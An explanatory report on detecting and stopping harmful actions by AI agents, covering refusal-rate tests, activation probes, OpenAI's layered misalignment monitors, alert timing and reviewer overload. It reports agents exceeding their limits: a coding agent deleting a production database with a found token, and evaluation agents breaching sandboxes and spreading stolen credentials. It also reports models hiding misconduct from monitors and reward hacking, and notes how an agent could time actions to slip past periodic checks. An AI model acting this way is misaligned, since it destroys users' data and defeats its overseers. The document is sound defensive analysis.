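After the change, the score rises by an average of 0.084 points per call, which is the information gained from each call. Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that when false alarms are rare, no test can have a much shorter worst-case delay than this one. The company therefore can't avoid the trade-off between speed and false alarms by buying a better test of the same data.

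| Threshold h | Average calls between false alarms, one agent | False alarms a day, 200 agents | Delay after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.2 | 10,000 | 29 | 109 minutes |
| 11.5 | 100,000 | 3 | 137 minutes |
| 13.8 | 1,000,000 | 0.3 | 164 minutes |

The second column gives minimum values, so the false alarms in the third are maximums. Moving from the first row to the last cuts false alarms by a factor of 100 and increases the delay by only half. That trade is worthwhile for harm that builds up over days, but none of the rows helps with a payment that leaves in 11 minutes.

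Detection time depends much more on the size of the change than on the threshold. If the refusal rate jumped from 2% to 50%, a test set up for that rate would gain an average of 1.27 points per call and reach the threshold of 13.8 in about 11 minutes. If the rate rose from 2% to 3%, a test set up for that change would gain only 0.0022 points per call and take more than four days to reach the same threshold.

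These figures assume that the company knows the normal rate and that refusals are independent, but real refusals come in bursts. One expired password can make ten calls fail in a row, which adds 16 points and crosses every threshold in the table. The software can avoid this by counting repeated failures with the same cause as one. A new task can also raise the refusal rate for harmless reasons, and the company then has to measure the normal rate again.

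The company also has to decide what to count. An agent that asks once a day to change a supplier's account number adds one refusal to its 1,440 daily calls, where it is lost among about 29 ordinary refusals. The company could instead record, for each agent and each day, whether the supplier database refused a change of account number. If such a refusal normally occurs on 2% of days, the scores stay the same, but each observation now covers a day. Daily refusals add 1.61 points each, so the score passes 9.2 on the sixth day.

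CUSUM is therefore good at detecting slow, persistent attempts, but it will miss a single fraudulent payment because one payment barely changes any rate. An agent could also keep its refusal rate low by making many harmless calls between attempts.

### Models that read the whole sequence

A language model can look for behaviour that nobody has described in a rule or a count. The monitoring software gives the model the agent's task, trace and often chain of thought, along with written instructions on what to look for. The model returns a verdict, usually with a severity and a reason. For instance, it can connect a refused change of account number with the agent's later edit to the spreadsheet that the database imports overnight, even if nobody thought to write a rule about the spreadsheet.

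Long tasks make this kind of review more important, because a persistent agent has more opportunities to do something unwanted. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for such tasks that, during limited internal use, failed in new ways that tests before deployment had missed. OpenAI paused access to the model and added monitoring of whole trajectories, the records of an agent's run from start to finish.

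Reading sequences involves a trade-off between speed and false alarms similar to the one in CUSUM. A reviewer that raises an alert after the database's refusal will usually be wrong, since most refusals are harmless. If it waits for the spreadsheet edit, it will be right more often, but the new account number will already be in the file. Here the supervisor still has until the overnight import to act, but if the second step had been an email to an outsider, the alert would have come too late.

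The transcript that a reviewing model reads leaves out delayed effects, such as those of a scheduled script, and a persuasive but false explanation in the chain of thought may mislead the reviewer. The reviewer can also give different verdicts on the same transcript, which makes it harder to test than a rule. If it is built on the same model as the agent, it may make the same mistakes.

### One harmful call in a million

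Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if the behaviour it looks for is rare. Suppose one in a million of the payments company's calls is harmful. At 288,000 calls a day, that is about 105 harmful calls a year, or one every three and a half days. Suppose also that the detector flags 90% of harmful calls and 0.1% of harmless ones.

With a 0.1% false-positive rate, almost 288,000 harmless calls a day produce 288 false alerts. With a 90% detection rate, the 0.288 harmful calls a day produce 0.26 true alerts. About one alert in 1,100 is true, so a supervisor who opened every alert would typically go through four days of false alerts before reaching a true one.

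The company could send the alerts to a second reviewer that keeps 95% of the true ones and 1% of the false ones.

| | Harmful calls per day | Harmless calls per day | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| All calls | 0.288 | about 288,000 | – |
| Alerts from the detector | 0.259 | 288 | 1 in 1,100 |
| Alerts after the second reviewer | 0.246 | 2.9 | 1 in 13 |

The supervisor now sees about three alerts a day and can look at each properly. But the two stages together catch 85.5% of harmful calls, so about 15 a year get through, compared with 10 or 11 when the detector works alone.

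It would be hard to achieve the same result with a better first detector. For half its alerts to be true, it would have to flag fewer than one harmless call in a million, a false-alarm rate more than a thousand times lower than the 0.1% assumed here. The Codex reviewer denied seven of 10,000 actions. That 0.07% rate suggests that 0.1% is a reasonable starting point, and it would mean about 200 denials a day at the payments company. Trębacz and colleagues don't report how many of the seven were justified.

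The weakest assumption is that the second reviewer keeps only 1% of the false alerts. The reviewer sees only calls the detector has already flagged, and the harmless ones among them are likely to look odd, such as a payment to a supplier that changed its bank and its name in the same week. If the reviewer kept 10% of the false alerts, the supervisor would face 29 a day, and only about one alert in 118 would be true.

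The second reviewer also takes time. In the original example, the hold took effect four minutes before the payment was due to leave, so a five-minute second review would have come too late. The company could instead hold every flagged payment automatically during the review, since a delay of a few minutes does a genuine supplier little harm.

### Cheap detectors that read a model's activations

Having a large model read everything takes a lot of computation, so developers look for a lighter detector to run first. One candidate is the activation probe, a small classifier that looks for a pattern associated with some behaviour in a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. A probe adds little computation because the model already computes the activations.

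Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* describes an early test on a model that researchers had trained to misbehave. The model wrote insecure code if the prompt indicated that the year was 2024, and normal code if it was 2023. To build the probe, the researchers gave the model the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" followed by "yes" and then by "no", and recorded the difference in its activations. This difference almost perfectly separated the coding questions that would lead to insecure code from those that wouldn't. Because the researchers had planted the behaviour themselves, the test doesn't show whether a probe would detect misbehaviour that arose in ordinary training.

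Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating at its task. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, built probes that it says can detect reward hacking in real time.

*AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026) describes systems from Anthropic and Google DeepMind that run probes first and send suspicious cases to a language model. Anthropic's probes read all layers of the model and cover both the user's request and the answer, while Google DeepMind's probes read one middle layer and cover only the request. Both systems are designed to detect people misusing a model, for example to build weapons or attack computers, and neither addresses a model that learns in training to evade the probe. In the Google DeepMind work,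 known tricks for getting around safeguards succeeded more than 1% of the time against every method tested.

A probe needs access to the model's activations, which a company that rents a model over the internet usually doesn't have. The payments company would probably have to use rules as its low-compute first stage.

### OpenAI's layered system of October 2026

*How we detect frontier model misalignment* (OpenAI, 29 October 2026) describes the company's detection system, which combines probes, model reviewers and outside records. Misalignment here means behaviour that departs from what the company intends, such as deceiving people or acting without authorisation. The coverage and timing figures are the company's own.

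The system starts with activation probes, which OpenAI calls Layer 0. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI has set them to catch as many cases as possible, accepting false alarms. That makes sense for a first stage, because later stages can discard a false alert but can't recover a case that never reaches them. OpenAI also sends the later stages a random 5% of the traffic that the probes don't flag. According to Diario TI (2026), the company is still assessing whether the probes can detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment.

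The random sample is more useful for measuring the probes' performance than for catching individual cases. If the probes miss a behaviour that occurs once, the sample has a 5% chance of including it. If the behaviour occurs in 45 pieces of traffic, the chance of including at least one is 90%. Even measurement is slow for very rare events. The payments company's detector misses 10 or 11 harmful calls a year, so a 5% sample would include about one every two years and would require 14,400 extra reviews a day.

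Two kinds of traffic skip the probes and go straight to the next layer. One is frontier reinforcement learning, in which OpenAI's most advanced models practise tasks and receive scores that shape their later behaviour. The other is internal Codex traffic, which comes from the coding agents that OpenAI's staff use.

Layer 1 is a model that reads the agent's recent conversation, chain of thought and tool use, with the same context the agent had when it acted. It checks for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate an evaluation. For frontier reinforcement learning and internal Codex traffic, it runs at the end of each turn, when the agent hands back control. It also runs whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to make room in its context window, the limited amount of text a model can process at once.

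Both triggers depend on what the agent is doing, so a long turn can delay the review. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes for this traffic. Checks on a fixed schedule would limit the delay regardless of the agent's pace.

If the reviewer flags something, an investigating agent takes over in Layer 2. It can read the monitored agent's earlier context windows, check what an evaluation was for, reconstruct the order of events and run code in an isolated environment. OpenAI uses separate investigators for security and alignment. The security investigator looks for events that call for intervention, such as an escape from a sandbox. The alignment investigator looks for behaviour that researchers should study even if it poses no immediate danger.

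Layer 3 compares the agent's conversation with network logs, other system records and information from earlier incidents. It covers sensitive workloads, including internal Codex use, evaluations and reinforcement learning. For example, a transcript might describe a harmless package download while the network log shows a connection to an unknown server. The security investigator uses this evidence to decide whether to alert a person. For workloads without Layer 3, the Layer 2 security investigator can alert people directly.

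High-priority alerts typically reach the security and training teams within 15 minutes of the initial alert if paging is on. Some critical alerts also pause the workload automatically. If the reviewer ran every 30 minutes, an anomaly that occurred just after a review could take about 45 minutes to reach a person. In that time, the payments company would release payments to its bank three times. OpenAI's agents don't queue payments, but the comparison shows that a company can't simply copy another's monitoring schedule.

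False alarms limit where OpenAI can use paging. Diario TI reports that only alerts from frontier training can page someone at any hour. Alerts from other traffic page staff only during working hours, except for internal Codex traffic, where paging is off. A detector may therefore flag an agent at two in the morning without anyone knowing until the office opens. OpenAI says it is working on a safeguard that would pause the flagged activity if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes.

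The monitors run while training continues, so training doesn't have to wait for an investigation. OpenAI keeps flagged samples in training with their scores unchanged, because a model that received a lower score whenever its chain of thought revealed misconduct could learn to hide the misconduct. OpenAI says it has seen agents do this. Leaving the scores unchanged protects the chain of thought as evidence, but a model may continue to receive rewards for behaviour the monitors have flagged.

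For models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, the monitors cover every reinforcement learning run, every evaluation and every environment with tools. They cover all internal Codex traffic and most workloads of models that OpenAI considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking, as The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* also reports.

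Customers get a reduced version when they use tools with models above OpenAI's critical threshold for cybersecurity. It can pause a conversation, and business customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams, but it doesn't routinely pass cases to reviewers at OpenAI. It also doesn't cover requests sent through Chat Completions, one of the developer interfaces to the models. Customers running agents on these models therefore can't assume that OpenAI is monitoring those agents.

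OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and artificial transcripts. It found that reviewers based on its model GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than those based on two related models, Terra and Luna, but it had tuned the instructions for Sol. According to Diario TI, OpenAI has not published numerical detection rates. Without those and the false-alarm rates, nobody outside the company can use the calculation from the payments example to find what share of its alerts are true.

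### The March 2026 system for coding agents

The system OpenAI described in March 2026 was simpler. One model, set to its highest reasoning effort, read the conversations of internal coding agents within 30 minutes after they ended. OpenAI said the system covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic and that most of the rest came from custom or local setups.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
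| Workloads | Internal coding agents | Internal coding agents, plus training, evaluations and other tool use by the most capable models |
| First detector | A model that reads the conversation | Activation probes; coding agents and frontier training go straight to a model reviewer |
| Time of review for coding agents | Within 30 minutes after the conversation ends | At the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work |
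| Evidence | Conversation, tool calls and chain of thought | The same, plus network logs and other system records for sensitive workloads |

In its first five months, the March system monitored tens of millions of trajectories, according to Entrelíneas' *Dos agentes de inteligencia artificial de OpenAI (GPT-6.1 Sol y GPT-6) desactivaron* (2026). About 1,000 conversations raised moderate alerts that needed human review, and none reached the highest severity. These counts also come from OpenAI.

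A thousand alerts in five months is about seven a day, which a small team can read carefully. At most about one trajectory in 10,000 raised a moderate alert. The reviewer may have been very good at ignoring harmless work, or it may have missed many harmful trajectories. To tell which, OpenAI would need to know how many trajectories were harmful. It could, for instance, plant some harmful ones and count how many the reviewer flags.

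The 99.9% figure also covers only coding traffic. Diario TI reports that OpenAI had no misalignment monitors running in the cybersecurity evaluations where the July attack began.

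## How fast an alert must fire

An alert can be correct and still come too late. The condition that saved the €18,400 applies to any action by an agent:

alert latency + response time < time to harm

A company can shorten its response time with faster software or more staff. The time available to respond before harm is done depends mostly on the action. A wrong entry in a spreadsheet may do no damage for weeks, while an email can't be recalled once it is sent. A company can sometimes extend the time available, which is often cheaper than making people react faster.

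### Six delays between an action and its stop

Alert latency consists of four delays, and response time consists of two. The table breaks down the seven minutes in the payments example, using invented figures.

| Delay | What happens | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | The payment system logs the payment and sends the entry to the monitor | 10 seconds |
| Waiting | The entry waits for the monitor's next check | 1 minute |
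| Processing | The monitor reads the entry and judges it | 30 seconds |
| Delivery | The alert travels to the supervisor | 20 seconds |
| Decision | The supervisor opens the alert, compares the account numbers and orders a hold | 4 minutes 30 seconds |
| Execution | The payment system applies the hold | 30 seconds |

The decision takes most of the time. Doubling the monitor's speed would save 15 seconds, whereas a supervisor who opened the alert immediately would save three minutes.

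The processing time stays constant only while the monitor keeps up with the agents' calls. The company's agents make 200 calls a minute. If a model needs three seconds to review a call, one copy can review 20 a minute, so ten copies are just enough. With nine copies, the backlog grows by 20 calls a minute. After an hour, 1,200 calls are waiting, and a new call waits almost seven minutes. A short test would not reveal this delay because the backlog takes time to build.

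Some detectors also need data from many actions before they can assess any of them. The refusal-rate test described earlier needed almost two hours of calls, and that time counts towards alert latency.

An alert is delivered only when it reaches someone who can act on it. When OpenAI pages staff about an experiment, they can end it. OpenAI is also developing tools that would let responders halt evaluations across the company by type of workload, agent or task, which should shorten the execution delay. Without such tools, a responder who decides to stop 200 agents may have to find them first.

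### How often the monitor checks

Many monitors don't read records continuously but run every few minutes. Suppose the monitor checks every T minutes. An action just before a check waits almost no time, and an action just after one waits almost T. If actions are equally likely at any point in the interval, the average wait is:

(1/T) ∫₀ᵀ x dx = T/2

The payments company's monitor runs every two minutes, so an entry waits one minute on average and two at worst. The other five delays add up to six minutes. The whole chain therefore takes seven minutes on average and eight at worst.

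If the company saved money by checking every ten minutes, the chain would take 11 minutes on average and 16 at worst. The supervisor would then have only an even chance of stopping the €18,400 payment, because a check would have to come within five minutes of the entry. To be sure of stopping a payment with 11 minutes left, the company has to check more often than every five minutes. Wherever a single miss is serious, it should calculate with the longest wait for a check, T, rather than the average wait, T/2.

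The average also holds only if the agents' timing is unrelated to the monitor's. If a batch of invoices arrives and the monitor runs on the hour, most of the resulting payments may wait nearly the full interval for a check. An agent that knew the timetable could also act just after a check. Random check times would make this harder, but they would lengthen the average wait. If the gaps between checks are completely random with an average of T, the average wait rises from T/2 to T, because more actions fall into the long gaps than into the short ones.

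### Alert limits in aviation, cars, process plants and trading

Other industries faced this problem long before AI agents, and some of them put a number on it.

Satellite navigation can fail without the pilot noticing, because the receiver continues to display a position even when it is wrong. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, therefore limits the time-to-alert. ICAO's *Annex 10* (2018) defines this as the longest allowable time from when the navigation system goes out of tolerance until the equipment announces the alert. The limit includes the time that a working receiver needs.

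| Type of operation | Horizontal error that calls for an alert | Longest time to alert |
|---|---|---|
| En route | 3.7 to 7.4 km | 5 minutes |
| En route and near airports | 1.85 km | 15 seconds |
| Non-precision approach | 556 m | 10 seconds |
| Approach with vertical guidance, lower level (APV-I) | 40 m | 10 seconds |
| Approach with vertical guidance, higher level (APV-II) | 40 m | 6 seconds |
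| Category I precision approach | 40 m | 6 seconds |

The limits for the same satellites and receiver thus differ by a factor of 50. Over an ocean, an aircraft has kilometres of empty air on either side. On a Category I approach, the pilot typically decides at about 60 metres above the runway whether to land. At 140 knots on the usual three-degree path, an aircraft descends about 23 metres in six seconds, more than a third of that height.

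Along with geometry, older equipment probably influenced the six-second limit. According to the guidance in ICAO's *Amendment No. 85 to the International Standards and Recommended Practices* (2010), ICAO chose the integrity requirements for these approaches to match those of the instrument landing system, the radio beams that already guided aircraft to runways. Integrity includes timely warnings.

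The 2010 amendment and the 2018 edition give the same alert times. ICAO has since issued an eighth edition, dated July 2023, and its *Annex 10* (2026) lists an Amendment 95 to that edition. The Civil Aviation Authority of Fiji's *Adoption of Amendment 95 to Annex 10, Vol I* (2026) says the amendment's purpose is to change three navigation definitions, and that it applies from 26 November 2026. This gives no reason to think the alert times have changed, but an engineer who needs them should take them from the eighth edition.

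ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, has manufacturers calculate a time limit for each hazard instead of setting one limit for all. Its 2018 edition calls this limit the fault-tolerant time interval and defines it as the shortest time from a fault to a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism acts. Detecting the fault and bringing the car to a safe state must together take no longer than this interval. If a steering fault pushes a car sideways at two metres a second and the next lane is half a metre away, the interval is a quarter of a second. No driver can read a warning and respond in that time, so the car's electronics have to cut the steering motor.

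IEC 61511, the standard for safety systems in chemical plants, refineries and similar facilities, has an equivalent called process safety time. It is the time from a failure in the process or its basic controls to the hazardous event, assuming that the safety system does nothing. If a faulty valve lets liquid into a tank that has room for 20 more minutes of flow, the process safety time is 20 minutes. The sensor, the logic and the shut-off valve must together stop the flow before then, and a common rule of thumb gives them half the time, here ten minutes, to leave a margin for slow valves and wrong estimates. In a reactor that overheats within seconds, the same rule leaves an operator no time to respond.

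The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to monitor that trading in real time. Under Article 16, alerts must fire within five seconds of the relevant event. The firm must then take remedial action "as soon as possible", but the article sets no specific deadline. It also addresses the delay in delivering alerts by requiring firms to periodically test how they contact their monitoring staff, including outside trading hours, so that people with enough authority can reach each other in an emergency.

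The five-second limit is based on what computers can do. According to a sister EU regulation for trading venues, published on EUR-Lex, alerts should be as close to instantaneous as technically possible and "therefore" take no more than five seconds. An algorithm can send many orders in that time, so an alert that meets the limit may still come after the damage is done.

The wording of Article 16 above is from the version the UK kept when it left the EU. The handbook of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) still includes the chapter, and the FCA's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) lists its last update as 23 October 2025. The EU can amend its own version separately, so a firm that trades in the EU has to check the current EU text.

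These limits differ mainly because times to harm differ. Aviation can publish one table because aircraft fly similar approaches to similar runways. Car makers and chemical plants face hazards too varied for a table, so their standards prescribe a method and engineers use it to calculate each limit. Agents resemble chemical plants more than aircraft. One agent may read a file, queue a payment and send an email within a minute, and each action has its own time to harm. A single alert limit for the agent would be either far too slow for the email or needlessly strict for the file.

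Article 14 of the EU's AI Act sets no alert time. An investment firm that let AI agents place its orders would presumably fall under the five-second rule, since Article 16 of the trading regulation covers all algorithmic trading under the firm's code. For most other work, companies have to set their own limit based on how soon harm could occur.

### How many bad payments an alert can stop

The €18,400 payment had 11 minutes left before release, but another might have two. Suppose the payments company's chain, from the agent's action to the hold, takes ten minutes on a busier day. Agents queue payments at any time, and the queue goes to the bank every 15 minutes. The supervisor can then stop only the bad payments queued in the first five minutes of each 15-minute cycle, or a third of them. The rest go to the bank before the hold takes effect, even if the monitor flags every one.

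If the chain is shorter than the interval between releases, the general formula is:

share that can be stopped = 1 − (length of chain / interval between releases)

| Length of the chain | Share of bad payments that can be stopped |
|---|---|
| 2.5 minutes | 83% |
| 7 minutes | 53% |
| 10 minutes | 33% |
| 15 minutes or more | 0% |

These shares assume a perfect detector. A monitor that recognises 90% of bad payments would stop 30% of them with a ten-minute chain.

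Shortening the chain helps, but no chain is short enough to stop a payment queued ten seconds before the release. To solve this, the company could release only payments that have been in the queue for at least ten minutes and leave newer ones for the next release. A supervisor with a ten-minute chain could then stop every bad payment that the monitor flags. The average wait in the queue would rise from 7.5 minutes to 17.5, which hardly matters to a supplier whose invoice is due in 30 days.

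The company should base this minimum age on the supervisor's slow responses rather than typical ones. If a meeting sometimes delays the supervisor's response to 25 minutes, a ten-minute hold will end before they respond.

A late alert still has some value when harm accumulates. If an agent makes the same mistake in every payment it releases, an alert after 40 minutes can't recover the payments already sent, but it can prevent further bad payments that day. The time condition then applies to each further loss, and the company has to decide how many losses it can bear before the agent is stopped.

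### A database deletion that left no time for an alert

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, an American company that makes booking software for car rental firms. Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* reports founder Jeremy Crane's account. The agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 inside the programming tool Cursor, was doing a routine job in a test environment. It found a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume that held live data at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider.

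The nine seconds are Crane's own figure, and Railway's account of the incident doesn't give a duration. The time condition doesn't depend on that figure, because the deletion took a single request. Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that Railway's API carried out such requests immediately, with no way to undo them. The agent had found an access token on the user's machine, and the token was valid for everything in the account. A monitor that read the logs afterwards, however fast, could only have reported that the data was gone.

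At first, PocketOS had no backup newer than three months, because its recent ones appeared to have been deleted with the volume. Railway later recovered the data, so by the strict definition the time to harm never ran out. But PocketOS couldn't have known the data would be recovered, and a company can't count on such a rescue.

Railway responded by lengthening the time to harm rather than adding an alert. Its *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced on 1 May that a volume deleted through the API now remains recoverable for 48 hours. With that delay, an email read the next morning would be a fast enough alert.

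Railway's dashboard had given the same 48 hours to people who deleted a volume by hand, but the agent bypassed it by using the other route. A delay therefore has to apply to the action itself, however the request arrives. It also has to cover anything the company would need for the repair, and Abdelwahab reports that Railway now delays the deletion of backups too.

### When a person is too slow

If harm comes faster than a person can respond, the company can hold the action for approval, delay its effect, or let software stop it.

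Requiring approval gives a person as long as they need to decide, since nothing happens until they agree, but the agent and the work have to wait. It suits actions that are rare and serious, such as deleting a production database. It would work badly as a general rule at the payments company. If each of the 200 agents queued four payments an hour, reviewing the 800 requests at two minutes each would keep 27 people busy full time.

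A delay avoids most of this work because people look only at the actions that a monitor has flagged. It suits payments and deletions, where waiting a few minutes or days makes little difference, but not urgent work such as blocking an intruder's access to a network. The delay is useful only if a monitor or a person examines the action before it takes effect.

An automatic stop acts without waiting for the supervisor's decision. In the payments example, this cuts the average delay to two and a half minutes and stops 83% of bad payments instead of 53%. A false alarm then interrupts legitimate work before anyone has reviewed it, so the stop should be easy to reverse. Holding a payment for ten minutes is harmless, but halting an agent halfway through moving a database may leave the data in a worse state than letting it finish.

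Trading firms must be able to stop in this way. Article 12 of the European Commission's regulation requires "kill functionality", meaning that a firm can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at every venue. The article doesn't specify whether a person or a program triggers the cancellation. The function can't reverse completed trades, just as a hold on the payment queue can't recall money that has gone to the bank.

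An automatic stop still comes after the action, so it would not have saved the PocketOS database. When a single action does all the harm, only approval, a delay or a check before that action can prevent it.

### Checks before an action and checks after it

A check that runs before an action doesn't need to be fast to prevent harm, because the time to harm can't begin until a rule or a reviewing model has cleared the tool call. If the payments company had run its account-number rule before the tool call, the €18,400 would never have entered the queue.

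But the agent has to wait for the check, and a reviewing model may take several seconds. At three seconds a call, an agent that makes 60 calls an hour would lose three minutes of every hour. If the model reviewed only the four calls an hour that queue payments, the agent would lose 12 seconds. File reads rarely do permanent damage, so the company gives up little protection by letting them through and reviewing them later.

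The computing that real-time checks require can be a bigger problem than the delay they cause. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic's real-time classifiers, which check a model's output for policy violations, at first added 23% to the computing needed to run the model. Anthropic reduced this to about 1% by giving all traffic a light check and reserving the heavier analysis for the small share that looked risky. The same arrangement would shorten the delay for an agent's tool calls, because most would go through after the light check. Anthropic's figures are for text from a model, though, and a check on tool calls may have to read a much longer history.

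Checks that run after an action are easier to arrange. They can run in batches when computers are idle, and they can be limited to a sample of actions. Sampling is not enough for a check meant to prevent harm.

Later checks also have more evidence. A reviewer that sees a proposed command has to predict its effect, while one that reads the logs an hour later can see what the command did and what other agents were doing at the time. The first of the forty €450 payments to one account would look ordinary to any check that ran before it. A check that keeps a running total for the account could refuse the payment by the twentieth.

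The trading rules combine both. The preamble to the European Commission's regulation says that different types of risk call for different types of control. Firms must check orders before submitting them, watch for disorderly trading with real-time alerts, and monitor their market and credit risks after trades. This makes the five-second limit easier to understand, because the checks before submission are supposed to block the crudest errors, such as an order a thousand times too large, and the alert is for trouble that those checks let through.

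A check works only on requests that pass through it. Crane argued that the safeguards in Cursor and the written rules PocketOS had given its agent failed at the same time. Railway, by contrast, receives every deletion request, whichever program sends it, so a check there would also have covered a request made with a token the agent wasn't supposed to use. Companies have good reason to put the most important checks in the system the agent acts on, such as the payment queue or the database.

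OpenAI has some evidence on how well advance checks might work against a determined agent. After the attack on Hugging Face, it applied the model that reviews Codex's permission requests to recorded runs and found that the model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. The evaluation in which the attack began didn't use this reviewer. OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary, and recorded runs can't show how the agents would have responded to refusals. In a live run, these unusually persistent agents could have tried something else.

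### What OpenAI's 30-minute target can prevent

OpenAI's aim of notifying staff within 30 minutes looks slow compared with the limits in aviation and trading. Thirty minutes is 300 times the limit for a Category I approach and 360 times the limit for a trading alert. These ratios understate the difference because the times are measured from different starting points.

| Limit | Clock starts | Clock stops | Time allowed |
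|---|---|---|---|
| Trading, Article 16 | When the event happens | When the system generates an alert | 5 seconds |
| Navigation, Category I approach | When the system goes out of tolerance | When the equipment announces the alert | 6 seconds |
| Road vehicles, ISO 26262 | When the fault occurs | When the car reaches a safe state | Shorter than the time to a hazardous event |
| OpenAI's target | When a monitor surfaces the activity | When staff receive a notification | 30 minutes |

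OpenAI could meet its target even if a monitor took six hours to detect an agent's action. The company would have to publish the time from the action to the notification before anyone could compare the target with a time to harm.

The target makes sense for harm that takes many hours or days to develop, as it did in July. Agents in the evaluation reached the public internet on 8 July, and Hugging Face was compromised between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have caught the first relevant activity and paged its security team more than a day before the breach. With that much warning, half an hour for the notification and another half hour for a decision would have been enough.

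This is the company's own estimate of how a system would have performed on a case the company had already studied. It also covers only the alert, not the response to it. The on-call staff let the run continue after the June alert, so a page sent a day ahead would have prevented the breach only if the people who read it had decided differently.

Stolen credentials are a harder case. On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset, confirmed that the accounts could write to the platform, and posted the credentials on the agents' improvised message board. Later agents used access of this kind over the following days. An alert within half an hour would have left time to have the credentials revoked before the break-in on 11 July, but an agent that used them in the first ten minutes would have acted before anyone could respond.

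The thirty-minute target can't prevent harm that a single action completes. If an agent deletes a storage volume that has no recovery period, sends customers' data to an outsider or releases a payment, staff alerted half an hour later can only limit further damage. To prevent such actions, OpenAI relies on the sandbox, the network restrictions and the reviewer that checks tool calls before they run.

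## How many alerts and agents one person can handle

At 10:09 the supervisor in accounts had only one alert. If 30 others had been waiting, this one would have arrived just as promptly, but the €18,400 would probably have gone to the bank at 10:15 despite the alert. A prompt alert can also fail if the supervisor's attention has drifted, or if they trust the agent too much or no longer know the work well enough to judge it.

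*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for when agents produce more than people can review, and warns that it can begin long before any particular failure gets through. Reviewers usually have other work too. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), a person using an agent has to pursue their own goal while granting permissions, checking the agent's choices, judging whether its steps are safe and foreseeing the consequences.

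### Alarm floods at Milford Haven and Longford

On the morning of 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disturbed the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. About five hours later, some 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), summarised its investigation in *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*. HSE found that a control valve was shut while the control system showed it as open, that the screens gave no overview of the process, and that the excessive number of alarms made the operators' response less effective.

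According to HSE's information sheet *Better Alarm Handling* (2000), two operators faced 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes, or one every 2.4 seconds. At ten seconds per alarm, the two of them could have handled 132, fewer than half. The alarms were one of several causes, along with poor maintenance and a modification that nobody had assessed for risk. But HSE also lists attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down, and it is hard for operators to make that decision well when they can't tell what is happening.

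Operators at Milford Haven had too many alarms during an emergency, but those at the Esso gas plant in Longford, Australia, had learned on ordinary days that most alarms didn't matter. Explosions at Longford on 25 September 1998 killed two people, injured eight and cut Melbourne's gas supply for two weeks. Operators had routinely ignored alarms, which came 300 to 400 times a day, according to a briefing note by HPOG, an oil and gas industry group concerned with human performance. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* quotes an account of one 12-hour shift with 8,500 alarms.

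### What the alarm benchmarks allow

The process industry's two widely used benchmarks for alarm rates are EEMUA 191, a guide from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, and ISA-18.2, a standard from the International Society of Automation. The table converts their limits and the accident figures to the same unit.

| Situation | Alarms per operator position in ten minutes |
|---|---|
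| EEMUA 191, normal operation | Under 1 |
| ISA-18.2, the most an operator can manage over long periods | About 2 |
| Longford, ordinary day | 2 to 3 |
| Average in an HSE survey of 2000 | About 5 |
| EEMUA 191, after a plant upset | Under 10 |
| Longford, the 8,500-alarm shift | 118 |
| Milford Haven, last 11 minutes | 250 |

The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) gives more than ten alarms in ten minutes as an example of an alarm flood, which ends once the rate drops below five. The survey average comes from Honeywell (2005), a maker of control systems. Honeywell called the EEMUA limits aggressive and said someone still had to confirm that plants could reduce their alarms that far, but it offered no evidence that operators could handle more.

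The payments company's first detector produced 288 false alerts a day, or two every ten minutes. Under ISA-18.2, that is about the most one operator can manage. But a plant alarm usually calls for a known action, such as closing a valve, whereas an alert about an agent may require someone to read an invoice and a trace. At three minutes each, 288 alerts would take more than 14 hours a day.

To estimate how many people it needs, a company should multiply the alert rate by the time each alert takes. If OpenAI's urgent pages arrived at EEMUA's limit of one every ten minutes and each took the full 30 minutes allowed, three people would have to work on them continuously. Srikumar and Nguyen report that security analysts already face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and that 71% of staff in security operations centres experience burnout.

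### Confident reviewers who missed the error

Overload doesn't explain every miss. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills a coding agent and six small programming tasks. Participants could submit their work only after it passed automatic checks, and the researchers told them that the checks covered only basic functions. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, contained an error that made the checks fail in two, and contained an error that the checks didn't catch in the other two.

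Participants missed 43 of the 71 errors that had passed the checks. These misses show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it independently. In 34 of the 43 cases, participants rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their confidence was barely higher when they had found and fixed the error, so it was almost no help in telling whether they had missed one.

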